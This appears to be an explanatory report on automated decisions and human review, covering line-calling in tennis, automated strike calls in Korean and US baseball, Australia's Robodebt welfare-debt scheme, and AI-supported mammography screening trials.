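The argument for keeping a person involved is stronger on clay, because the ball leaves a mark that the umpire can examine. A mark that plainly contradicts the cameras is like the broken leg in Meehl's example, a fact that the formula has missed. Most larger tour events on clay must now use electronic calling, and the lack of any appeal has caused high-profile complaints, according to *No ELC at Roland Garros?*. Tennis Majors understands that players would want umpires to be able to overrule the machine when the mark is clear. This seems a sensible compromise, but the Ruud dispute shows that the mark and the cameras can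 disagree and that nobody may be able to prove which is right.

### Defining the strike zone

The lines on a tennis court are painted, but the edges of baseball's strike zone are invisible. *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) uses interviews and league documents to describe how MLB began testing automated calls in 2019 and took seven years to decide what the system should measure.

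The rulebook defines the strike zone as a box above home plate. Its top is midway between the batter's shoulders and the top of the trousers, and its bottom is just below the kneecap, both measured as the batter prepares to swing. Umpires had judged this by eye for decades, but software needed exact points on the body, and the cameras had no measurement point between the hip and the shoulder. In 2023 MLB tried a zone based on the batter's stance, then went back to fixed percentages of standing height.

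Calling strikes exactly by the rulebook's box also caused trouble. A curveball can drop so steeply that it clips the box and still looks far too low when the catcher receives it. Under the rulebook this pitch is a strike, but umpires usually call it a ball. They warned that "the dugouts are going to go crazy" if they called it a strike. MLB replaced the box with a flat rectangle, first at the front of the plate and then at its midpoint, where fewer of these pitches count as strikes.

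MLB set the height of the strike zone partly for commercial reasons. It tried tops between 51% and 56% of the batter's height, hoping that batters would put more balls in play, because fans like action. A smaller zone reduced strikeouts but increased walks. The league settled on a zone from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height, which slightly reduced strikeouts in testing.

Korea defines the strike zone differently from MLB. Since 2025 its zone has run from 27.04% to 55.75% of the batter's height and extended 2 cm beyond each side of the plate. For a batter 180 cm tall, the top is about 100 cm above the ground in Korea and 96 cm in MLB, so the same pitch can be a strike in Korea and a ball in MLB. Korea's published rules do not specify whether the whole ball must be inside the zone, so Cho and Lee (2026), in *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?*, inferred the answer from the calls. A rule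 that counts any contact with the zone as a strike matched 98.6% of the calls, compared with 93.0% for a rule that requires the whole ball to be inside.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the technology has in effect become the rule. A camera can measure very accurately whether a pitch crossed a rectangle, but people had to choose the rectangle. An umpire whose call differs from the camera's measurement may be following an older understanding of the strike zone.

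### Korea automates every call

Korea's top baseball league has used automated ball-strike calls in every regular-season game since 2024. The umpire hears each call through an earpiece, and nobody can challenge it.

Cho and Lee studied more than a million pitches from 2021 to 2026. Calls matched the automated zone 91.6% of the time in 2023, when umpires made them, and 98.6% from 2024 on. Some of that improvement arises because the automated zone did not yet apply in 2023, so umpires were not trying to match it.

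Two effects of the umpires' discretion disappeared when the machine took over. Umpires had favoured whichever player was losing the duel between pitcher and batter. On borderline pitches, they had been 6.1 percentage points more likely to call a strike when the batter was well ahead, and 6.7 points less likely when the batter already had two strikes. Their calls had also been influenced by "framing", in which a catcher receives a pitch in a way that makes it look like a strike. Some catchers were consistently better at this than others.

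The new zone also helped some players and hurt others. Umpires had called much the same zone for everyone, but the automated zone scales with the batter's height, so taller batters faced more high strikes. Pitchers soon learned to throw higher, but Cho and Lee found no sign that batters changed their decisions about when to swing.

These changes made little difference to results. A catcher who was good at framing pitches had been worth a few runs a season, and umpires' slight favouritism towards star batters had been worth about one. The change in the zone's shape added at most one strike in every 23 turns at bat. Automation made the calls much more consistent, but a league that keeps its umpires loses fairly little.

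### Challenges in Major League Baseball

MLB umpires still call every pitch. Only the batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge a call, and managers may not take part. The player must tap their head immediately after the call, and the stadium screen then shows where the ball went. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only if the umpire was right. A team that has run out gets another at the start of each extra inning.

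In a ball-strike challenge, a machine checks a person's decision, which is the reverse of the appeals in earlier sections. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, counted 8,447 challenges in 1,974 games up to 24 August 2026, or 4.28 a game. The system overturned 53.6% of the challenged calls. Blum (2026), in *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*, gave a figure of 54% for the full regular season.

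Catchers were the best challengers. In the first 1,050 challenges, catchers won 60% of theirs, batters 47% and pitchers 48%, though pitchers made only 21, according to CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors*. Catchers, who have the best view, from directly behind the plate, stayed far ahead of batters over the whole season. Batters improved in the playoffs, when teams also challenged more, according to the Associated Press' *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall* (2026).

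A player has to judge whether a challenge is worth the risk as well as whether the call was wrong. If overturning the call would gain *G* runs and losing a challenge would cost *C* runs, the player should challenge when the chance of being right is greater than

*C* / (*G* + *C*)

Suppose a team loses the equivalent of 0.1 runs when a challenge fails. Cho and Lee put the average value of a strike at 0.135 runs, so a typical challenge needs a 43% chance of success to break even. If the call is worth half a run, a 17% chance is enough.

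Players do not always follow this logic. *Challenge or Pass?* (2026) compares two calls from first innings, both with two outs. Starling Marte did not challenge a called third strike that was outside the zone according to tracking data, and the inning ended with two teammates on base. Nathaniel Lowe successfully challenged a first-pitch strike with nobody on base, when much less was at stake.

Baseball players seem to take more chances on challenges when a call matters more. By mid-June, the automated ball-strike system had overturned 46.5% of challenged calls in the most important situations and between 51% and 57% in the others, according to Baseball-Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026). Players may also judge pitches worse under pressure, which would produce the same pattern. Skill at challenging had a small effect on runs. The Cincinnati Reds gained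 16.8 runs from challenges over the season, about one every ten games, while Cleveland lost 13.4.

Most wrong ball-strike calls probably still stand despite challenges. Umpires call about 150 pitches a game, and one website that grades them rated individual umpires 91% to 96% accurate in 2025. That implies 6 to 14 wrong calls a game, of which challenges correct only about 2.3.

Lee and colleagues found that the strike zone umpires called in 2026 also moved towards the automated one by more than earlier trends would predict, although MLB introduced its new definition of the zone at the same time. After a call was reversed, umpires briefly adjusted their calls near the same edge of the zone as the reversed pitch, but the change did not consistently last into the next game. Their calls still varied with the count of balls and strikes, a habit that full automation eliminated in Korea.

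### Why MLB kept its umpires

MLB tried automating every ball-strike call in lower leagues from 2019, tested this alongside a challenge system from 2022 and then chose challenges. In its 2024 survey, 54% of players and coaches preferred challenges, 38% wanted umpires alone and 8% wanted full automation. Among fans, 47% preferred challenges, 30% wanted umpires alone and 23% wanted full automation.

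Doubts about the cameras only partly explain why some people prefer challenges, because those people accept the cameras' ruling when it matters most to them. Many players and fans also enjoy what full automation would remove. They regard framing as an art, and choosing when to challenge has become another part of the game. The survey did not establish how many wrong calls they would accept to keep these things, but the Korean results suggest that they would accept few.

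Calls are also easier to correct in baseball than in tennis. Play usually pauses after a pitch that the batter lets go by, so the umpire can simply change a strike to a ball. The video for each challenge lasts about ten seconds, or less than a minute a game in total.

The umpires' preferences are less clear. MLB executives told Wang and colleagues that some umpires would rather hand over every call to the machine than have their mistakes shown on the stadium screen.

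## Welfare debts: Australia's Robodebt scheme

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Its software often lacked the fact it needed, unlike the cameras on a tennis court, which measure where the ball landed. By law, a person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight, but the software worked from tax records that often gave only a total for the year. Between 2015 and 2019 the government used it to claim unlawful debts from about 433,000 people. Automation was attractive because there were too many cases for officials to investigate one by one, but the software could not decide them accurately.

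### What officers did before

The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, had for years made machine-aided decisions about overpayments. It compared the earnings that recipients reported with those that employers reported to the tax office. A mismatch did not prove an overpayment, so the department used mismatches only to choose about 20,000 files a year for an officer to review. The officer read the file and contacted the recipient. If that did not explain the difference, the officer required the employer to supply detailed pay records, according to the Royal Commission's overview of the scheme, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

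In 2015 the government planned 866,857 reviews covering three past financial years. At the old pace they would have taken 43 years. Ministers expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through these reviews. The savings depended on keeping officers out of the process. After the full launch in September 2016, the department sent out 20,000 notices a week, about the number of files its officers used to review in a year.

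The scheme's scale was partly the government's choice. Officers had already reviewed the most suspicious files from those years, and the Commission thought they had probably recovered most of the money. Many of the remaining mismatches were likely to be small or innocent.

### How averaging created debts

If a recipient did not explain a mismatch, the software used income averaging, which divided the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole financial year.

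Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13, correctly reporting no income. The software averages the year's earnings of A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight, so it wrongly counts A$1,000 of unreported income in each fortnight on benefits, or A$13,000 in total.

The alleged debt is the amount by which this imaginary income would have reduced the person's benefit. Suppose, for simplicity, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. An income of A$1,000 a fortnight would reduce it by A$450. Over 13 fortnights that makes a debt of A$5,850, which the scheme's 10% penalty raises to A$6,435, even though the person owes nothing.

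Suppose a second person earns A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, claims benefits for the second half and reports no income. This person really was overpaid A$5,850, and averaging gives the correct amount. Both people have the same annual income and the same benefit record, so no calculation based on those figures can distinguish them.

The employer could have prevented the first mistake by giving the exact dates of the job, but employers only had to give the financial year. According to an expert report for the Royal Commission, described on Austaxpolicy, students were especially exposed because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. Officers had occasionally used averaging before Robodebt. LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* reports that they usually did so with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the result was reliable.

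### Who had to prove the debt

Officers had previously needed to find evidence of a debt, but Robodebt required recipients to disprove one, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, and some of their employers had since gone out of business. The department left its compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

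Many people never responded. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% made contact, and some letters probably went to old addresses. If people didn't respond, the software averaged their annual income figure. It also did this to some people who logged on and confirmed the figure because it was correct, without warning them that it would be averaged. By 27 January 2017 the online system had produced averaged debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those it had dealt with, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*.

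People could appeal, but in practice the process was almost fully automated. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (AIhub, 2023) quotes the Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts".

### Refunds and settlements

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion and collected about A$751 million of it from 381,000 people, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). On average, it claimed about A$4,070 from each person affected and collected about A$1,970 from each person who paid. *A Trust Framework for Government Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that 470,000 debts were refunded or cancelled.

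In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts solely from averaged tax data, and the Federal Court declared that such data could not establish a debt on their own. The government announced refunds the following year. In June 2021 the court approved a class action settlement of A$112 million and declared debts invalid where the department had relied only on averaged tax data, with no evidence that the person had earned a steady income. The declaration does not rule out averaging when such evidence exists. The judge called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration" but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful.

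The Royal Commission, which reported in July 2023, uncovered thousands of documents that changed that account. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The claimants went back to court, and in June 2026 a judge of the Federal Court of Australia replaced the first settlement with one worth up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million in compensation (*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, 2026). Most eligible people can choose between a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 and an individual assessment of their losses. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after a death that a Robodebt had contributed to. The last payments are due by July 2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended.

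SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The two settlements make up about A$660 million of that, so the rest appears to be the debts themselves, which nobody lawfully owed. The New Daily (2023) reported an estimate that better measures the scheme as an investment, in which it cost A$941 million and saved A$406 million. On those figures, the scheme lost about A$535 million before the class action.

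### What failed

In 2015 the department also had staff handle some cases manually, but it still relied on the tax data if the recipient did not reply. Putting people back into the process would have achieved little if they had to follow the same rule.

The rule was wrong from the start. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. A February 2015 memo told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few weeks later did not mention averaging and said that no legislation was necessary.

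The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by intentionally misleading colleagues who were preparing that proposal and the other, in 2017, by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. It cleared four other people of corruption, including Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet. The Royal Commission had criticised Morrison for allowing Cabinet to be misled when he did not ask why the legal advice had apparently changed.

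By January 2017 the media had run many stories about wrong debts, including one about a young man's suicide. In April the Ombudsman nevertheless concluded that the system followed the law, and ministers used this finding to answer critics. In August 2018 a law firm advised the Department of Social Services in a draft that averaging was not permissible. Nobody finalised the advice or acted on it, and the scheme continued for another 15 months.

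*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes work by Kereopa-Yorke and others, who blame a missing layer of governance between the policy and its operation. The scheme had no channel for escalating problems, for example, and no published criteria for reviewing a decision. Both would have helped staff who saw wrong debts, but they might not have stopped the scheme, because senior officials already had the main objection in writing. The officials' conduct explains why Robodebt lasted so long, but the debts were wrong because of the rule used to calculate them.

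### Whether the case says anything about AI

Robodebt did not use AI. Elea Wurth, a Deloitte partner who studied the system for the Royal Commission, described it as "relatively basic" automation that could not learn from its mistakes, according to InDaily's *Surge in Centrelink robodebt complaints a ‘red flag’ for watchdog* (2023). On this view, the scheme was an unlawful policy carried out by computer, and we can learn little from it about more capable systems. Clerks with calculators could have done the same division. A modern AI system could read payslips and notice that somebody had stopped work in December.

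But clerks would have worked much more slowly, and some would probably have noticed that the answers were absurd. Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, thought the report's main message was that "there should have been a human in the loop".

The stronger reason to worry about automation is that it repeats the same error in every similar case. Suppose officers decide 400,000 cases and each decision has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. They will make about 4,000 mistakes, and the total will rarely be more than about 130 above or below that. Now suppose one rule decides all the cases, with a 1% chance of being wrong in all of them and a 99% chance of being wrong in none. The expected number of mistakes is still 4,000, but the actual number is either zero or 400,000.

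The cost formula in the first section gives the same result for these two arrangements if each mistake does the same harm. But 400,000 simultaneous mistakes do more harm per person because they overwhelm the people who could correct them. The department had to bring in many temporary staff to handle enquiries about Robodebt. An AI model that decides every case can create the same problem, even if it is wrong less often than a simple formula.

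An error that affects many cases is easy to find. Even if averaging had been wrong in only 30% of cases, the chance of finding no mistakes in a random sample of 20 would have been 0.7²⁰, or less than one in a thousand. An official could have exposed the problem in 2015 by checking 20 sets of payslips. But the department launched the online system without properly evaluating either the pilot or the manual version.

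### What human review would have needed

A reviewer who saw only the data the software used would have divided A$26,000 by 26, got A$1,000 and approved the debt. To catch the error, the reviewer needed to know what the person had earned each fortnight, from payslips, bank statements or the employer. The reviewer also needed the authority to drop a case if that evidence was missing, since a person's silence might only mean the letter had gone to an old address. To protect everyone else, there had to be a way to halt the whole scheme when the same mistake kept appearing.

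Such reviews are expensive, but perhaps less so than the government assumed. Suppose each one took four hours of an officer's time at A$70 an hour. Reviewing all 866,857 cases would have cost about A$243 million and taken roughly 400 people five years. The government expected those cases to yield A$1.1 billion, or about A$1,270 each, so by its own forecast it could have afforded proper reviews.

But the forecast was much too high, and many reviews would have cost more than they recovered. The sensible response would have been to review fewer cases, starting with the largest mismatches, as officers had done before 2015.

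### Why appeals did not stop the scheme

On appeal, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, set aside a number of debts because averaging alone could not prove what somebody had earned. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. It did not take the rulings to a higher level of the tribunal, where it might have lost more publicly. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients could not easily learn that people like them had won.

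The department tried something similar in the Federal Court. In 2019 government lawyers advised the department that it had no legal basis for a debt claimed from a woman named Masterton. The department then recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling on averaging. A second case, brought by a recipient named Amato, led to the court's declaration in November 2019, almost three years after the mistakes became public.

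*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) makes the same criticism of appeals as a safeguard, that they helped some individuals while the system kept pressuring thousands of others, many of whom never contested their debts. Appealing was also difficult because the notices did not explain how the department had calculated the debt. When a fixed rule fails on appeal, every other decision based on it becomes doubtful, whereas a baseball umpire who loses a challenge may well have called the next pitch correctly.

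The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language, offer a clear route to review and make their rules available to independent experts. It also recommended that a body audit such systems and that important first-level tribunal decisions on welfare be published. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms since then protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper causes.

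Australia's welfare system has made mass errors besides Robodebt. In October 2026 the government invited more than 50,000 people to seek compensation for unlawful suspensions of their payments, according to Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026). One useful safeguard would require an agency that loses an appeal over an automated rule to stop collecting money under that rule until it has checked a sample of the other cases.

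## Breast cancer screening: reading mammograms with AI

Mistakes in breast cancer screening are much harder to find than Robodebt's. When a radiologist misses a cancer, it may go unnoticed for two years. Cancers are also rare among women who are screened. Swedish radiologists find about 5 for every 1,000 women, so they may read a hundred mammograms (breast X-rays) in a row without seeing one. A woman can wait a few days for her result, so the case for automation depends on scale and precision rather than speed.

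European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram independently. In Germany, if either reader finds something suspicious, both discuss it with a head radiologist, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025). If the suspicion remains, the screening programme recalls the woman for further tests such as ultrasound.

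Recalling a woman who turns out to have no cancer is a false positive, which causes her worry and sometimes leads to a biopsy. Clearing a woman who does have cancer is a false negative. Programmes can't count false negatives directly, because women with a clear result have no further tests. Instead they count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear result and before the next screening (or within two years of a woman's final screening). This substitute is imperfect because some interval cancers grew after the scan, and some missed cancers turn up only at the next screening.

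### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on AI in screening comes from MASAI, a trial at four sites in southwest Sweden. According to *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), 106,106 women came for screening between April 2021 and December 2022, and all but 172 took part. After each scan, a computer randomly assigned the woman to standard double reading or to reading with AI. The 16 radiologists worked in both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read.

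In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, but the radiologists were supposed to read the scan before turning the marks on. For the riskiest 1% of scans, they were told to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of these women.

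The software decided how many people would look at a scan and indicated how suspicious the scan looked, but it never decided whether to recall anyone.

Radiologists with AI found 338 cancers among 53,043 women, 29% more than the 262 found without AI among 52,872 women. They recalled 83 more women, but the additional cancers account for 76 of those recalls, so false positives rose by only seven. They also did 44% fewer readings.

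Removing the second reader cannot have increased detection, so the gain presumably came from the AI's scores and marks. Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to make radiologists more alert on high-risk scans and slower to recall women with low-risk ones. This relies on the same suggestibility that causes automation bias. The trial tested all the changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. An earlier Spanish study that Hernström and colleagues describe gives a hint about the effect of the second reader. Two radiologists read every scan with AI help, which saved no labour, and detection rose by about as much as it did among women of the same age in MASAI.

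Finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some would never have caused harm. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were "in situ", meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. None of the increase was in the lowest-grade cancers of the milk ducts, which are the most likely to be harmless.

### What happened to interval cancers

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the trial's final results in January, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presented this as a 12% reduction, but the uncertainty runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so chance could easily explain the difference.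 The trial aimed only to show that interval cancers would not be more than 20% more common with AI, and it narrowly succeeded.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. The formula is

*sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)*

Finding a harmless cancer raises this measure as much as finding a dangerous one. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Without AI, many of the other 65 would probably have been found at the next screening, a year or two later. Others might never have caused harm, and some of the gap may be due to chance. Results from the next round of screening would help to separate these explanations, because if AI led to earlier detection, fewer cancers should be found in the AI group in that round.

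There were also fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59). These results are encouraging, but the numbers are small. The trial used only one make of scanner and one AI system, and most of the radiologists were experienced. It also took place in a region that recalls few women.

### The results for 100,000 women

The trial's rates give the following totals for a programme that screens 100,000 women. Because of rounding, some sums are out by one.

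| | Standard double reading | Reading with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 207,500 | 115,500 | −92,000 |
| Women recalled | 1,942 | 2,093 | +151 |
| False positives | 1,447 | 1,455 | +8 |
| Cancers found | 496 | 637 | +141 |
| Interval cancers | 176 | 155 | −21 |

Standard screening uses slightly more than two readings per woman, apparently because the count includes meetings about difficult cases. At a minute each, the 92,000 readings saved would take about 1,500 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work. That saving is useful where radiologists are scarce, but the 141 additional cancers found matter more. The true number of additional cancers could plausibly be between 45 and 250. Even if it were 45, a programme would have good reason to use the AI without any labour savings, provided that most of those cancers were dangerous.

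### The PRAIM study in Germany

PRAIM was much larger than MASAI, with 461,818 women, 119 radiologists and scanners from five manufacturers. Its software, Vara, worked differently. It tagged 57% of scans as normal and had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist first read the scan without help. If the radiologist saw nothing wrong in one of the most suspicious scans, an alert showed where the software suspected cancer. Radiologists rejected about half of the 2,233 alerts they saw, but those they accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses, 12% of the cancers found in the AI group.

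In the study by Eisemann and colleagues, radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each scan, so scans were not assigned at random. The radiologists could see the "normal" tags before choosing. Some read the scans tagged normal with the AI software, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for examining suspicious cases. This left more of the likely cancers in the comparison group and made the AI look less effective. The researchers discovered this pattern during the study and had to change their analysis.

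The analysis corrected for this by giving more weight to scans that were about equally likely to end up in either group, based on who read them and whether the software had tagged them as normal. The correction changed the results a great deal.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before correction | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after correction | 6.7 | 5.7 |
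| Women recalled, before correction | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, after correction | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The correction more than doubled the estimated improvement in detection and turned a clear rise in recalls into a slight fall. It may well be right, since the researchers found almost no effect when they ran the same analysis on a placebo that should have had none. But the correction can only allow for differences that the analysts know about, whereas random assignment in MASAI also balanced unknown differences, apart from chance. More than half of PRAIM's additional cancers were also in situ, and the study has not yet reported interval cancers. Some of PRAIM's researchers work for the company that makes Vara.

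PRAIM still makes it less likely that MASAI's gains in Sweden depended on 16 particular radiologists or one brand of software.

### When AI predictions did not help radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) got a much less encouraging result with chest X-rays. They hired 227 radiologists to assess X-rays of past patients, drawn from a set of 324. Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The AI gave only the probability of each disease and did not mark anything on the image. Since many lung conditions have no definitive test, the researchers measured accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

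The AI by itself was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their errors by 4%.

The average conceals two opposite effects. Radiologists improved when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, and got worse when the AI was unsure. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how a radiologist's opinion changes:

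*log odds after seeing the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds before)*

The odds are the chance that the disease is present divided by the chance that it is absent. An ideal reader would set both *b* and *d* to 1 and count only the evidence that the AI adds to what the reader has already seen. The researchers estimated *b* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as an independent opinion, although it came from the same X-ray.

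Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a radiologist and an AI each put one patient's chance of having it at 30% because of the same faint shadow. The right answer is still 30%, since the AI's estimate adds no new information. A radiologist who gave full weight to both opinions and treated them as independent would arrive at 62%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist arrives at about 40%.

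In this model, a radiologist who gives the AI too little weight loses some of its benefit but never makes a worse decision than they would without it. Counting the same evidence twice can make decisions worse, and it does the most harm when the AI is unsure, because the radiologist then revises a sound opinion for no good reason.

### Giving each case to a person or to the AI

Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should decide each case, assuming that a radiologist costs $10 a case and the AI costs nothing. For one common finding, a cloudy area in the lung, the AI should decide nearly every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should take more cases, up to about half. They should not see the AI's prediction in most of the cases they take, because showing it to them saves no time, and where it helps them, the AI alone usually does even better.

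Rajpurkar, who co-authored the experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol made a similar case in a 2025 editorial. They called for a clear separation of roles, according to RSNA (2025), the radiological society that published the editorial.

This conclusion depends on radiologists continuing to make the same mistakes. In the study, they had no chance to learn from the outcomes of their cases, as they might in a hospital. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, found that radiologists with a better idea of their own accuracy gained more from the AI, which suggests that training might help. Practice also changes how people respond to AI. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis followed nearly 400 radiologists as their hospitals introduced AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the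 clots that the AI reported at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned when to trust the AI, or become less willing to overrule it.

The breast-screening studies suggest a possible way to avoid the problem. In both MASAI and PRAIM, the AI marked suspicious spots, which a radiologist can examine and judge to be cancer or not. A radiologist given only a probability can do little except adjust an estimate. Radiologists in both studies were also meant to form their own opinion before seeing the marks. Nobody has tested whether these features explain the better results, and MASAI differed in other ways too. But it would be premature to keep radiologists and AI apart in breast screening because of an experiment on chest X-rays.

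### Letting AI clear scans alone

In MASAI, a radiologist still read every scan. The next step would be for AI to clear the lowest-risk scans without a human reading them. Agarwal and colleagues recommend something close to this for cases where the AI is confident.

In PRAIM, radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 scans that the software tagged as normal, or one in about 5,800. A programme would lose these detections if radiologists stopped reading such scans. Each scan was read twice, so finding each cancer took about 11,600 readings, compared with about 140 in the other scans. At the average of 39 seconds that Eisemann and colleagues recorded for scans tagged as normal, that is 126 hours of reading per cancer. Radiologists also recalled 68 women from this group for each one found to have cancer.

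Many people would think finding one cancer is worth 126 hours of a radiologist's time. But a country without enough radiologists could use those hours to screen more women. If AI cleared the normal scans there too, radiologists could find nearly 50 cancers in 126 hours.

Eisemann and colleagues estimated that with automatic clearance, detection would have been 16.7% higher than without AI, instead of 17.6%, and recalls would have fallen by 15%. The detection estimate may be slightly optimistic. Radiologists using their ordinary software found cancer in the normal-tagged scans almost twice as often as those using the AI software. The numbers are small and the groups were not randomly assigned, but one possible reason is that radiologists looked less carefully once the software had tagged a scan as normal. If so, the true number of cancers in those scans is higher than 45.

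*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) reports that, in a Norwegian study, sending radiologists only the scans that AI rated as high-risk would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. At the detection rate of MASAI's standard group, that would be about 13 missed cancers per 100,000 women.

Those two estimates come from scans that radiologists had already read. The Institut national du cancer in France describes a prospective Spanish trial of 31,301 women in which AI picked out the low-risk scans and helped two radiologists read the rest. This reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that detection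 rose by 15%, but recalls rose by almost as much.

In a summary of the trial, lead researcher Elías-Cabot and colleagues report that it failed to show that the new method was no worse than double reading. The additional recalls are presumably the reason. But a scan that the AI clears cannot lead to a recall, so these recalls must have come from the scans that radiologists read with AI help. Recalls rose only with ordinary mammograms and remained stable with tomosynthesis, a form of 3D imaging. The trial therefore gives more reason to worry about how radiologists respond to AI than about automatic clearance.

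### Checking scans that nobody reads

Automatic clearance depends on a threshold, and the right threshold can change. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that researchers trying Google's system at 12 British sites had to reset the threshold because the new scans differed too much from the earlier ones. In MASAI, 7.2% of scans received the top score, instead of the expected 10%. Software updates can also change the scores. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that Norwegian radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. The figure for interval cancers stayed at about 45%.

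A badly set threshold wastes time or removes a second opinion when a radiologist still reads every scan. If the AI cleared scans automatically, the same error could lead to missed cancers, and nobody would notice at first, as happened when Wimbledon's line-calling system was switched off.

Randomly checking cleared scans would not help much, because a sample of 20,000 would contain only three or four cancers that radiologists could find, too few to distinguish an ordinary year from one with twice as many. It would be quicker to watch for sudden changes in the share of scans that the software clears, and to test every new version on scans of known cancers before using it.

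### Guidelines and liability

Official practice still relies on people to read the scans. In Germany's screening programme, a binding national guideline requires two radiologists to read each one. Agarwal and colleagues note that the AI tools the US Food and Drug Administration has approved for clinical decisions usually support a doctor rather than act alone. An expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* expects AI-supported reading to have a place in screening, but the panel is not a regulator, and the MASAI results it relies on do not cover automatic clearance.

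Several screening programmes in Sweden and Denmark already use AI in less ambitious ways, mainly because of staff shortages, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*. In Britain, a trial with 700,000 women at 30 sites is testing whether AI can replace the second reader, as Yesil (2026) reports in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*. Success there would support having one radiologist read each scan, but not removing radiologists altogether.

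Eisemann and colleagues say that guidelines still need to define when AI can replace double reading and what the legal consequences would be. If a radiologist misses a cancer, the patient knows whose judgement to question, but if AI alone clears the scan, responsibility could fall on the software company, the screening programme or whoever set the threshold. A programme should settle who is responsible before it starts, so that a woman with a late diagnosis does not have to establish which of them was at fault before she can claim compensation.

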